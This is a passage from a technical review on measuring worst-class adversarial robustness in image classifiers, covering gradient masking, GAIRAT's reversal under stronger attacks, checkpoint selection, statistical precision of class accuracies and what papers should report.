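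Soft labels could plausibly create the second problem but probably not the first. Zhao and colleagues used labels of 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. If the remaining probability was spread evenly over the other nine classes, then in a network that matched these labels exactly, the true logit would exceed each of the others by ln(0.95 × 9/0.05), or 5.1, for hard classes and by 2.8 for easy ones. Both gaps are far below the gap of about 17 at which rounding becomes a problem, but all nine wrong classes would have equal weight in the gradient. Loss weights could also change the size of the logits differently for each class, though their effect is harder to predict.

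The CW loss can also lead an attack in the wrong direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe an input at 0 that an attacker can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Raising the input lowers the true logit steeply at first, so an attack on the margin between the true and wrong logits moves to 2, where the classifier is still correct. The error is at −2, and an attack that aimed only to raise the wrong logit would have found it. They tested 17 defences with an attack that works first on one of the two logits alone and then on the margin. For six defences, this lowered robust accuracy by more than 2% compared with the best single attack they had tried before. They name label smoothing, a form of soft label, as a major cause, so fairness methods that use soft labels are worth testing with this attack.

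### Curvature, near misses and similar classes

Even a correct gradient describes the loss only close to the current image. If the loss curves more around cats than around cars, FGSM will miss a larger share of the vulnerable cats. An evaluator can measure this curvature by taking a full step against the sign of the margin's gradient and dividing the actual fall in the margin by the fall expected if the network were linear. If a class's average ratio is close to 1, the network is nearly linear around its images, while a ratio near zero means that FGSM is poorly suited to testing that class. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case in which curvature makes the gradient misleading.

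An FGSM gain can also come from a small increase in the budget FGSM needs to fool the network. Suppose FGSM needs a budget of 7.8/255 to fool the baseline on 200 of the 1,000 cat images and 8.2/255 to fool the new network on the same images, while PGD needs only 6/255 for either network. At the usual budget of 8/255, the new network's accuracy on cats is then 20 points higher than the baseline's under FGSM, but no higher under PGD. The gradients are useful in both networks, so a gain that disappears under a stronger attack does not prove gradient masking.

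It also matters which classes the attacked images are mistaken for. *DAFA* reports that a robust network mistakes attacked images of the worst class mainly for similar classes, such as cats for dogs. To test whether the similar classes were responsible, the researchers trained one network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four vehicle classes. The cat images were the same, but cats had the lowest robust accuracy in the first network and the highest in the second. In two-class tests, birds were easier to classify when paired with trucks than with horses, and hardest when paired with deer.

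*DAFA* extends the two-class model of Xu and colleagues by letting the distance between the classes vary. With the numbers used earlier for that model, the robust classifier's error under attack was 4.68% for the wide class and 3.06% for the compact one. Moving the compact class's centre from −2 to −3, farther from the wide class, lowers these errors to 1.12% and 0.76% under *DAFA*'s formulas and shrinks the difference between them from 1.62 points to 0.37. For CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy also rose with the average distance to other classes but showed no clear relation to variance, the property Xu and colleagues had emphasised.

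This concentration of errors gives targeted attacks an advantage. An attack aimed at "dog" uses all its steps on the most promising error for a cat, while an untargeted cross-entropy attack may use some of its steps on other classes. A fairness method that makes the wrong classes look equally likely could therefore raise the cat score under PGD while leaving cats vulnerable to attacks aimed at "dog". A method can also make cats harder to turn into dogs, so that they become easiest to turn into frogs. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) uses targeted attacks in training and aims them more often at the classes that most often appear as wrong answers. An evaluator of such a network should try every target, since the training may have protected against some better than others.

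### GAIRAT, the closest precedent

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method known as GAIRAT, which gives each training image its own weight in the loss. It counts the PGD steps κ for which the network still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of K, and sets

weight = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image has a weight of nearly 1 if PGD gets it misclassified at once, 0.5 if it stays correctly classified for five steps, and 0.00005 if it stays correctly classified for all ten. The network therefore learns mostly from the images that PGD gets misclassified quickly. On a WideResNet-32-10 trained on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reached 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 7.0 points above standard adversarial training. Under a longer attack, with five starts of 40 steps each, its lead was 4.2 points.

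In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and multiplied its logits by 10 when computing the attack. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was then only 43.89%. The same change made PGD weaker against a network with standard adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. They note that 200 steps of PGD with a very small step size had not exposed the weakness.

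Two later papers tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack. The table shows GAIRAT's lead, in percentage points, over standard adversarial training in average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), and the last from *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

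| Study and network | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 5.9 | −11.8 | −11.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 9.3 | −7.8 | −8.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 5.1 | −4.0 | −16.0 |

Wang and colleagues also ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and GAIRAT still led by 3.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 6.5 on the WideResNet. APGD's automatic step-size adjustment reduced the lead, and changing the loss then reversed it. This suggests that cross-entropy was the main reason PGD overstated GAIRAT's robustness.

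The papers explain the reversal differently. Hitaj and colleagues argue that weighting the loss masks the gradients, and Wang and colleagues call obfuscated gradients the probable cause. Gao and colleagues stress that PGD and CW succeed on different images. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2, so many images that seemed safe under PGD had little influence on training, even if CW could defeat them. This may well explain why so many images became vulnerable, but not why PGD missed them. PGD succeeded once the logits were rescaled, which is direct evidence that the original cross-entropy gradients were part of the reason.

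The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks" and argues that no defence trained on one attack should be expected to. That argument does not hold for PGD and CW, because they search the same set of altered images, and robust accuracy requires the network to withstand every image in that set. It would be fair if the attacks had different budgets or changed images in different ways.

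Attempts to repair the method removed most of its apparent advantage. Wang and colleagues based the weights on probability margins instead of PGD steps. Their method gained 6.3 points under PGD but lost 0.7 under AutoAttack when applied to standard adversarial training on the ResNet-18. It gained 1.0 point under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack when applied to TRADES. Gao and colleagues divided the weight between each image and its attacked copies, so that no image dropped out of training. Their method gained 1.9 points over standard training under PGD and 0.03 under AutoAttack.

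### What carries over to fairness methods

GAIRAT's reversal concerns average accuracy, and its weights vary from image to image, whereas methods such as WAT give all images of a class the same weight. Fair-ARD is more similar to GAIRAT because it also relies on the number of PGD steps, though it uses them to weight classes. Its small worst-class lead over RSLAD on the ResNet-18 also disappeared under AutoAttack. These similarities are a reason to test Fair-ARD for masking, but they don't establish that masking is why the lead disappeared.

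Class weights can produce real gains. In *DAFA*, adding only the class-specific loss weights to TRADES raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 28.1% under A³, the adaptive attack described earlier, which is a much stronger test than PGD. Adding only class-specific budgets raised it to 23.6%, and using both raised it to 30.5%, so most of the gain came from the weights. WAT's gain over TRADES also holds under AutoAttack.

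The experiments in *DAFA* support the claim that similar classes account for much of the worst class's weakness. The proposed effects of soft labels, curvature and near misses on reported fairness gains are inferences from how the attacks work. These effects could explain why *FERD*'s networks are so much less accurate under AutoAttack than under CW, but so could a poorly tuned CW attack. Testing the saved networks would help distinguish between these explanations.

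### The checks, class by class

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not defeat every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

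The absence of the checklist's warning signs is only weak evidence against gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

The evaluator should run the checks below on both the new network and the baseline, since an inflated baseline score can hide a real gain. The evaluator should also combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

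One check is to run PGD with more steps (20, 100 and 500), then with restarts from several random points, and plot each class's accuracy. If a class keeps losing accuracy, the original attack was too short, and its score should not be used. Restarts can also escape a misleading gradient. In the three-class example, PGD would have found the error if it had started at a = 2. A flat curve means only that more of the same search doesn't help, as GAIRAT's results under 200-step PGD illustrate.

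One check is to repeat the attack with cross-entropy, CW and the scale-free DLR loss, then with cross-entropy on logits multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, the range that Hitaj and colleagues used. CW alone is not enough, because it was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better across the networks that Croce and Hein tested. If attacks with another loss succeed on many more images of one class, cross-entropy overstated that class's robustness. If attacking the two logits separately succeeds on more images, the cause is probably the imbalance that *Imbalanced Gradients* describes. If attacks with all the losses succeed on nearly the same images, this kind of masking is less likely.

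One check is to increase the attack budget ε in stages from 8/255 to 255/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into solid grey, so accuracy should be no better than random guessing. The network gives the grey image only one label, so at least nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes must have a true robust accuracy of zero, even if the average is still 10%. At the maximum budget, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so all ten classes must reach zero. If a class stays above zero at 255/255, or its accuracy rises as ε increases, the attack is failing.

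Accuracy reaching zero at a large budget does not prove that the attack works well at 8/255. The results at intermediate budgets are still useful because they can reveal images that the attack barely fails to fool. If an FGSM gain of 10 points at 8/255 vanishes at 9/255, it probably came from such images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the relative robustness of two networks could change with the budget or the number of steps, which is another reason to publish the whole curve.

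**Black-box and transferred attacks.** Another check is to run Square Attack and to test each network on the adversarial examples made for the other. If images from a class survive the network's own gradient-based attacks but not one of these, that is strong evidence that the gradient-based attacks are inadequate for that class. If the images survive these attacks too, that is much weaker evidence that the gradient-based attacks are adequate. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that, in its tests, extra iterations or queries had a negligible effect on black-box attacks against adversarially trained networks, and even much larger budgets did not make the networks' robustness collapse.

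The table gives an invented example of a record showing which AutoAttack component caused each of the 1,000 cat images to be misclassified. Each image is counted at the first stage where it was misclassified, and the APGD-T row is split by target class.

| Stage | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 350 | 300 |
| APGD-CE | 370 | 320 |
| APGD-T, towards "dog" | 25 | 90 |
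| APGD-T, towards other classes | 5 | 30 |
| FAB-T | 0 | 0 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5 |
| Still correct | 250 | 255 |

After APGD-CE, the baseline still classifies 280 cat images correctly and the new network 380, a gain of 10 percentage points. After the full AutoAttack test, the gain is only half a point. On the new network, APGD-T succeeds on 120 images where APGD-CE failed, and three-quarters of them are misclassified as dogs. APGD-CE had therefore missed the cats' usual weakness, which is being mistaken for dogs. The evaluator can run untargeted APGD with the DLR loss on the same images to find out whether the loss or the choice of target made the difference.

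If FAB-T had fooled the network on many of the remaining images, the problem would probably have been how the APGD attacks searched within the budget. Square Attack's five successes are too few on their own to trigger AutoAttack's warning, but they are a reason to run Square Attack on the remaining cats from more starting points. If it keeps finding errors, the network needs to be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone can compare its worst-class score with the baseline's.

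## Test size, model selection and repeated training

A measured gain in worst-class robustness may not be real, even if the attack finds every adversarial example. The score also depends on the test images, the choice of checkpoint, and random variation between training runs. Any of these can change the score by more than many published gains.

### How precise a class accuracy is

A test set contains only a sample of the cat images that a network might meet. Let p be the probability that the network withstands the attack on a new cat image. Each test image then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent images has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

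standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n )

At an accuracy of 20%, the standard error of a class's measured accuracy is 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. It is 4.0 points for CIFAR-100, with 100 images per class, and 5.7 points for Tiny-ImageNet, with 50. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value. A measured 20% is therefore compatible with a true value between about 17.5% and 22.5% on CIFAR-10, and between about 12% and 28% on CIFAR-100.

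The normal approximation behind the two-standard-error rule fails when accuracy is near zero. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* lists a worst-class robust accuracy of 2% for CFA on CIFAR-100, or two of the class's 100 test images. An exact binomial interval for that result is 0.2% to 7%, which contains most published worst-class scores for the dataset.

The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances. On MobileNet-v2, *FERD* reports a worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 20.1% for its method and 13.7% for the best competing method, with standard errors of 1.27 and 1.09 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.27² + 1.09²), or 1.67, so the gain of 6.4 points is nearly four standard errors. On ResNet-18, the gain is 1.1 points, less than its standard error of 1.76. The next table gives the same calculation for other worst-class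 gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with gains and standard errors in points.

| Comparison | Scores (%) | Gain | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERD over DFHL, MobileNet-v2 | 20.1, 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| FERD over DFHL, ResNet-18 | 19.6, 18.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| ABSLD over RSLAD, ResNet-18 | 31.0, 25.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| ABSLD over WAT, ResNet-18 | 31.0, 29.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
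| CFOL over standard training | 32.0, 23.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The scores for CFOL, the method of Pethick and colleagues, come from PGD rather than the attack used in the other rows. Unlike the leads over close rivals, the large gains, mostly over methods that treat all classes alike, are well beyond what the choice of test images could explain. By this calculation, a gain of 1.1 points would need about 10,000 test images per class to reach two standard errors, ten times as many as CIFAR-10 has.

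### Comparing two networks on the same images

The calculation above assumes that each network was tested on its own random sample of images. In practice, researchers test both networks on the same cat images, some of which are easy for both networks and some hard for both. Those images add to the variance of each score but don't help determine which network is better. A paired test uses only the images that exactly one of the networks classifies correctly.

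Let b be the number of images that only the new network classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the baseline does. Then

gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For FERD's lead on the ResNet-18, b − c is 11. If the two networks' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 308 of the 1,000 images, and the formula would give a standard error of 1.76 points, as before. If they instead disagreed on 101 images, 56 in favour of FERD and 45 in favour of DFHL, the standard error would fall to 1.0 point. If the networks were equally good, each of those disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 32% of the time. The lead would reach two standard errors only if the networks disagreed on about 30 images or fewer.

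Pairing strengthens the evidence more for the larger gain. If the MobileNet-v2 students disagreed on 118 images, with the better student correct on 91 and the other on 27, the gain of 6.4 points would be six standard errors instead of nearly four. These splits are hypothetical because the published tables give only totals. Anyone with both networks can count the real ones, since an evaluation records which images each network classifies correctly under attack.

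The simple paired test works only if both networks have the same worst class. If one is weakest on cats and the other on deer, their minimums come from different images. The evaluator can then use a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 images of each class with replacement, recomputing both minimums from the recorded results, and repeating this several thousand times. The spread of the differences between the two minimums estimates the uncertainty of the gain, and no attack has to be rerun.

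### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Suppose that ten classes each have a true robust accuracy of 50% and 1,000 test images. The standard error of each class's measured accuracy is 1.58 percentage points, so by chance some classes will score a little above 50% and others a little below. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is 50 − 1.54 × 1.58, or 47.6%.

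The bias is much larger with more classes and fewer images per class. Suppose a hundred classes all have a true accuracy of 25%, with 100 images each. The standard error is then 4.33 points, and a normal approximation puts the expected minimum 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, at 14.1%. An exact binomial calculation gives 14.7%. A network with equal true accuracy on every class would thus appear to have a class with little more than half the average accuracy. Its NSD would be about 0.17 instead of zero, because sampling also spreads out the scores.

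Real classes differ in difficulty, which reduces the bias. If cats have a true accuracy of 20% and the next class 35%, cats will come last in practically every sample of 1,000 images, and their score is an unbiased estimate. The bias matters when the weakest classes have similar accuracies. In the standard network of Pethick and colleagues, the lowest class scored 23.5% and the lowest two averaged 24.0%, so the second-lowest scored 24.5%. If both had a true accuracy of 24%, the lower of their two scores would average 23.2%.

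Fairness methods can make this bias worse when they work. If a method raises the weakest class to the same 30% as three others, the expected measured minimum is about 28.5%. The baseline has almost no bias because one class is far behind the rest. Sampling can therefore make a real gain look smaller than it is. An attack that misses adversarial examples makes every score too high, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel.

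To avoid the bias, an evaluator can find the weakest class on one half of the test images and measure its accuracy on the other half. This estimate is less precise, because using 500 images raises the standard error at 20% accuracy from 1.3 to 1.8 points. Choosing the class before the test also avoids the bias. Cats are often the weakest class on CIFAR-10, so it is useful to compare accuracy on cats as well as the minimum.

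### What the worst-10% score changes

Zhao and colleagues use worst-10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet partly because each class has few test images. Averaging over several classes makes comparisons more precise. For a score of 5% on CIFAR-100, the standard error falls from about 2.2 points for a single class to 0.7 for the worst ten together, if we treat the choice of classes as fixed.

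Because that choice is not fixed, the downward bias remains. In the example with a hundred classes at 25%, the lowest ten would average between 17% and 18%, so the bias shrinks from about 10 points to about 7. On Tiny-ImageNet, the score averages twenty classes with only 50 images each. If all 200 classes had a true accuracy of 25%, the lowest twenty would average between 14% and 15%. Worst-10% scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, even for networks with equally uniform accuracy across classes.

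On CIFAR-100, ABSLD's worst-10% accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.7 points above the best rival's on ResNet-18 and 2.7 points above on MobileNet-v2. Even with the better precision, each difference has a standard error of about 1 point, before any reduction from pairing. The 2.7-point lead is probably more than sampling error, but the 0.7-point lead, which amounts to seven images, may not be.

### Choosing a checkpoint

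A training run produces a new version of the network after each pass through the data, or epoch, and researchers have to pick one to publish. Average robust accuracy usually changes little between neighbouring epochs late in training, but worst-class accuracy is much less stable. *CFA* reports that it can swing by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, and gives the following example from a single run.

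| Epoch | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 53.2 | 23.5 | 76.7 |
| 110 | 52.6 | 28.1 | 80.7 |

Two epochs changed the average by 0.6 points and the worst class by 4.6 points. One plausible reason is that the boundary between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, keeps moving during training. When it moves towards the dogs, the network gets more cats right and more dogs wrong, so the average hardly changes.

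Selecting by average accuracy would pick epoch 108, and selecting by worst-class accuracy would pick epoch 110. A paper that used the first rule for its baseline and the second for its new method could report a gain of 4.6 points even if both checkpoints came from the same training run of the same method.

*CFA* selects the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues apply this rule to every method they compare, but on CIFAR-100 they use worst-10% accuracy instead of worst-class accuracy. They take the mean instead of the sum, which ranks checkpoints in the same order. Using one rule for all methods is right, but worst-class accuracy varies much more between epochs than average accuracy, so it mostly determines which checkpoint is selected. The published worst-class score is therefore close to the highest that the run reached.

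Selecting the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy usually gives a score well above a typical one. If worst-class accuracy varied independently over 20 late checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be 3.7 points above their average. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, or that train for longer, still benefit more from this selection. ABSLD trains for 300 epochs, while *WAT* trains for 100.

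### Which images and which attack decide

Part of that excess is real, since some checkpoints protect cats better than others. The rest is luck with the images used to choose the checkpoint. If researchers choose on the test set, that luck inflates the published score. The test score is a fair estimate for the chosen network if they choose on a separate validation set, because the luck does not carry over to the test images.

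*WAT* separates validation data from test data most clearly. Li and Liu held out 300 training images per class from CIFAR-10 and 30 per class from CIFAR-100 for validation, and left the test sets untouched. They used the validation images both to set the class weights during training and to select the final network, and they state that they performed model selection for every method. As written, their selection rule finds each class's lowest validation loss over all epochs, takes the class for which this value is highest, and returns the network that achieved it. Loss is a sensible choice for such small samples because it changes even when no image goes from correctly to incorrectly classified, whereas with 30 images per class, a single image changes a class's accuracy by 3.3 points.

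*Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* (CFA; Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is less clear about model selection. Its method averages the network's weights over training and skips states whose worst-class robust accuracy falls below 20% on a validation set, which the code splits off before training starts. The main text does not say whether the final checkpoint was also selected on this set, which contains 2% of each class's images and would be small for that purpose. Two per cent of a CIFAR-10 class is 100 images, so a class accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, nearly as large as the difference between epochs 108 and 110.

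Zhao and colleagues state their rule for selecting a checkpoint but not which images or attack they used to apply it, so a reader cannot rule out that they selected on the test set. *FERD*'s experimental settings specify 220 epochs of training but no rule for choosing a checkpoint. The method assumes that the original training data are unavailable, and using the last checkpoint or selecting one with synthetic images would be more consistent with that assumption than selecting one with real labelled images.

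For networks trained from scratch, *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* presents "the best results under AutoAttack" for average and worst-class accuracy. If this means the best of several checkpoints on the test images, the checkpoint was selected using the same score that the paper reports. If the best average and the best worst-class accuracy came from different checkpoints, no single network achieved both.

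The attack used to select a checkpoint matters even when the images are held out. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD score favours robust checkpoints, but also those on which PGD happens to miss adversarial examples. Suppose one checkpoint scores 33% on its worst class under PGD and 29% under AutoAttack, and another scores 35% and 27%. Selection by PGD picks the second, which is worse under the stronger attack. Selection by FGSM would be dangerous because it can favour a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting.

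Running AutoAttack after every epoch takes too much computation for most groups. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist a few checkpoints with PGD on the validation set and choose among them with APGD-CE and APGD-T on the same images. The test set is then needed only once, for the final network.

### Repeated training

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so the same method produces a different network each time. Papers usually report one run, but *CFA* gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack over five independent runs: 20.1 ± 1.3% for standard adversarial training, 21.7 ± 0.5% for TRADES and 25.4 ± 2.0% for FRL.

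FRL beats TRADES by 3.7 points, with a standard error of √(2.0²/5 + 0.5²/5) = 0.9, so five runs of each method are enough to show that FRL does better on this test set. With one run of each, the standard deviation of the difference would be 2.1 points, and a paper could easily have reported a gain of 1.6 or 5.8. Standard training and TRADES are closer together. If the results follow a normal distribution, a single run of standard training would beat a single run of TRADES about one time in eight.

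Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval is 1.2 to 5.7 points for FRL's estimate of 2.0, and 0.3 to 1.4 points for TRADES's estimate of 0.5. These estimates are too rough to conclude that FRL is less stable than TRADES, although a method that keeps changing class weights and budgets might well be.

The main result tables in *WAT*, *FERD* and Zhao and colleagues give single figures without standard deviations. If their networks vary as much as the standard ones in *CFA*, training alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. ABSLD's 1.5-point lead over WAT and WAT's 0.9-point lead over cost-sensitive learning are both smaller than that. Randomness in the attack adds much less variation, at least to the average.

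Repeated training does not replace a larger test set. *CFA* tested all five networks per method on the same 1,000 images of each class, so their standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images. Training FRL fifty more times would give a more precise estimate of its performance on these images, but not on others.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the runs. They can average the lowest per-class robust accuracy from each run, which estimates how robust the weakest class is in a typical network. Or they can average each class's robust accuracy over the runs and then take the minimum, which identifies the class that the method protects worst. The second figure is never lower than the first, and it is higher if the weakest class changes from run to run, so researchers should state which one they report.

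### The same method against different baselines

The size of a gain also depends on how well the baseline performed. In *WAT*, the method leads TRADES by 8.4 points under AutoAttack, but in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, with the same type of network, dataset and attack, it leads by 3.6. The table gives worst-class accuracy in per cent for four of the methods that appear in at least two of the three papers. The *CFA* figures are means of five runs, and the FRL figures from the other two papers are for the version with weights and budgets.

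| Method | *CFA* | *WAT* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1 | – | 16.8 |
| TRADES | 21.7 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| FRL | 25.4 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| WAT | – | 30.1 | 29.5 |

WAT's lead over TRADES is 4.8 points smaller in Zhao and colleagues' results than in *WAT*. TRADES's higher worst-class score accounts for 4.2 of those points, and WAT's own score hardly changes. TRADES is no more robust overall there, with an average accuracy of 48.17%, compared with 48.64% in *WAT*.

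Selecting checkpoints for the worst class would produce a higher minimum with an almost unchanged average. But *CFA* also selects by the sum and reported 21.7%, so the selection rule alone does not seem to explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because 25.9% is more than eight of *CFA*'s standard deviations above its mean. The papers may differ in their training schedules, the images used for selection or the amount of training data held back, and the published numbers are not enough to separate these effects.

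The results for standard adversarial training moved in the opposite direction. TRADES leads it by 1.6 points in *CFA* and by 9.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' results. A new method that reached 26% would appear clearly better than TRADES in two of these papers but no better in the third.

Uneven tuning can also widen the gap between methods. For CIFAR-10, Li and Liu took the settings of FRL and cost-sensitive learning from the original papers but chose WAT's η from six values. For CIFAR-100, they also tuned FRL and cost-sensitive learning, trying five values for each. Tuning only the new method and using published settings for the others is common and easy to defend, but it gives the new method more chances to do well.

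Readers can compare a paper's baseline with published figures for the same network, budget and attack. If the paper's TRADES score is several points below those figures, some of its reported gain probably comes from the weak baseline.

### What a report should state

A paper that claims a gain for the worst class should state at least the following:

- the number of test images per class, and every class's robust accuracy for both the new network and the baseline, with the attack and budget
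- which class is the worst in each network, and the standard error of the gain
- the number of images that only the new network withstands and the number that only the baseline does, if the worst class is the same
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, the images and attack used for it, and confirmation that every method followed the same rule
- the last checkpoint's scores beside those of the selected one
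- the number of training runs per method, with the mean and standard deviation of the worst-class score and how the runs were combined
- whether the researchers trained the baseline themselves, how they tuned it, and how its scores compare with published ones
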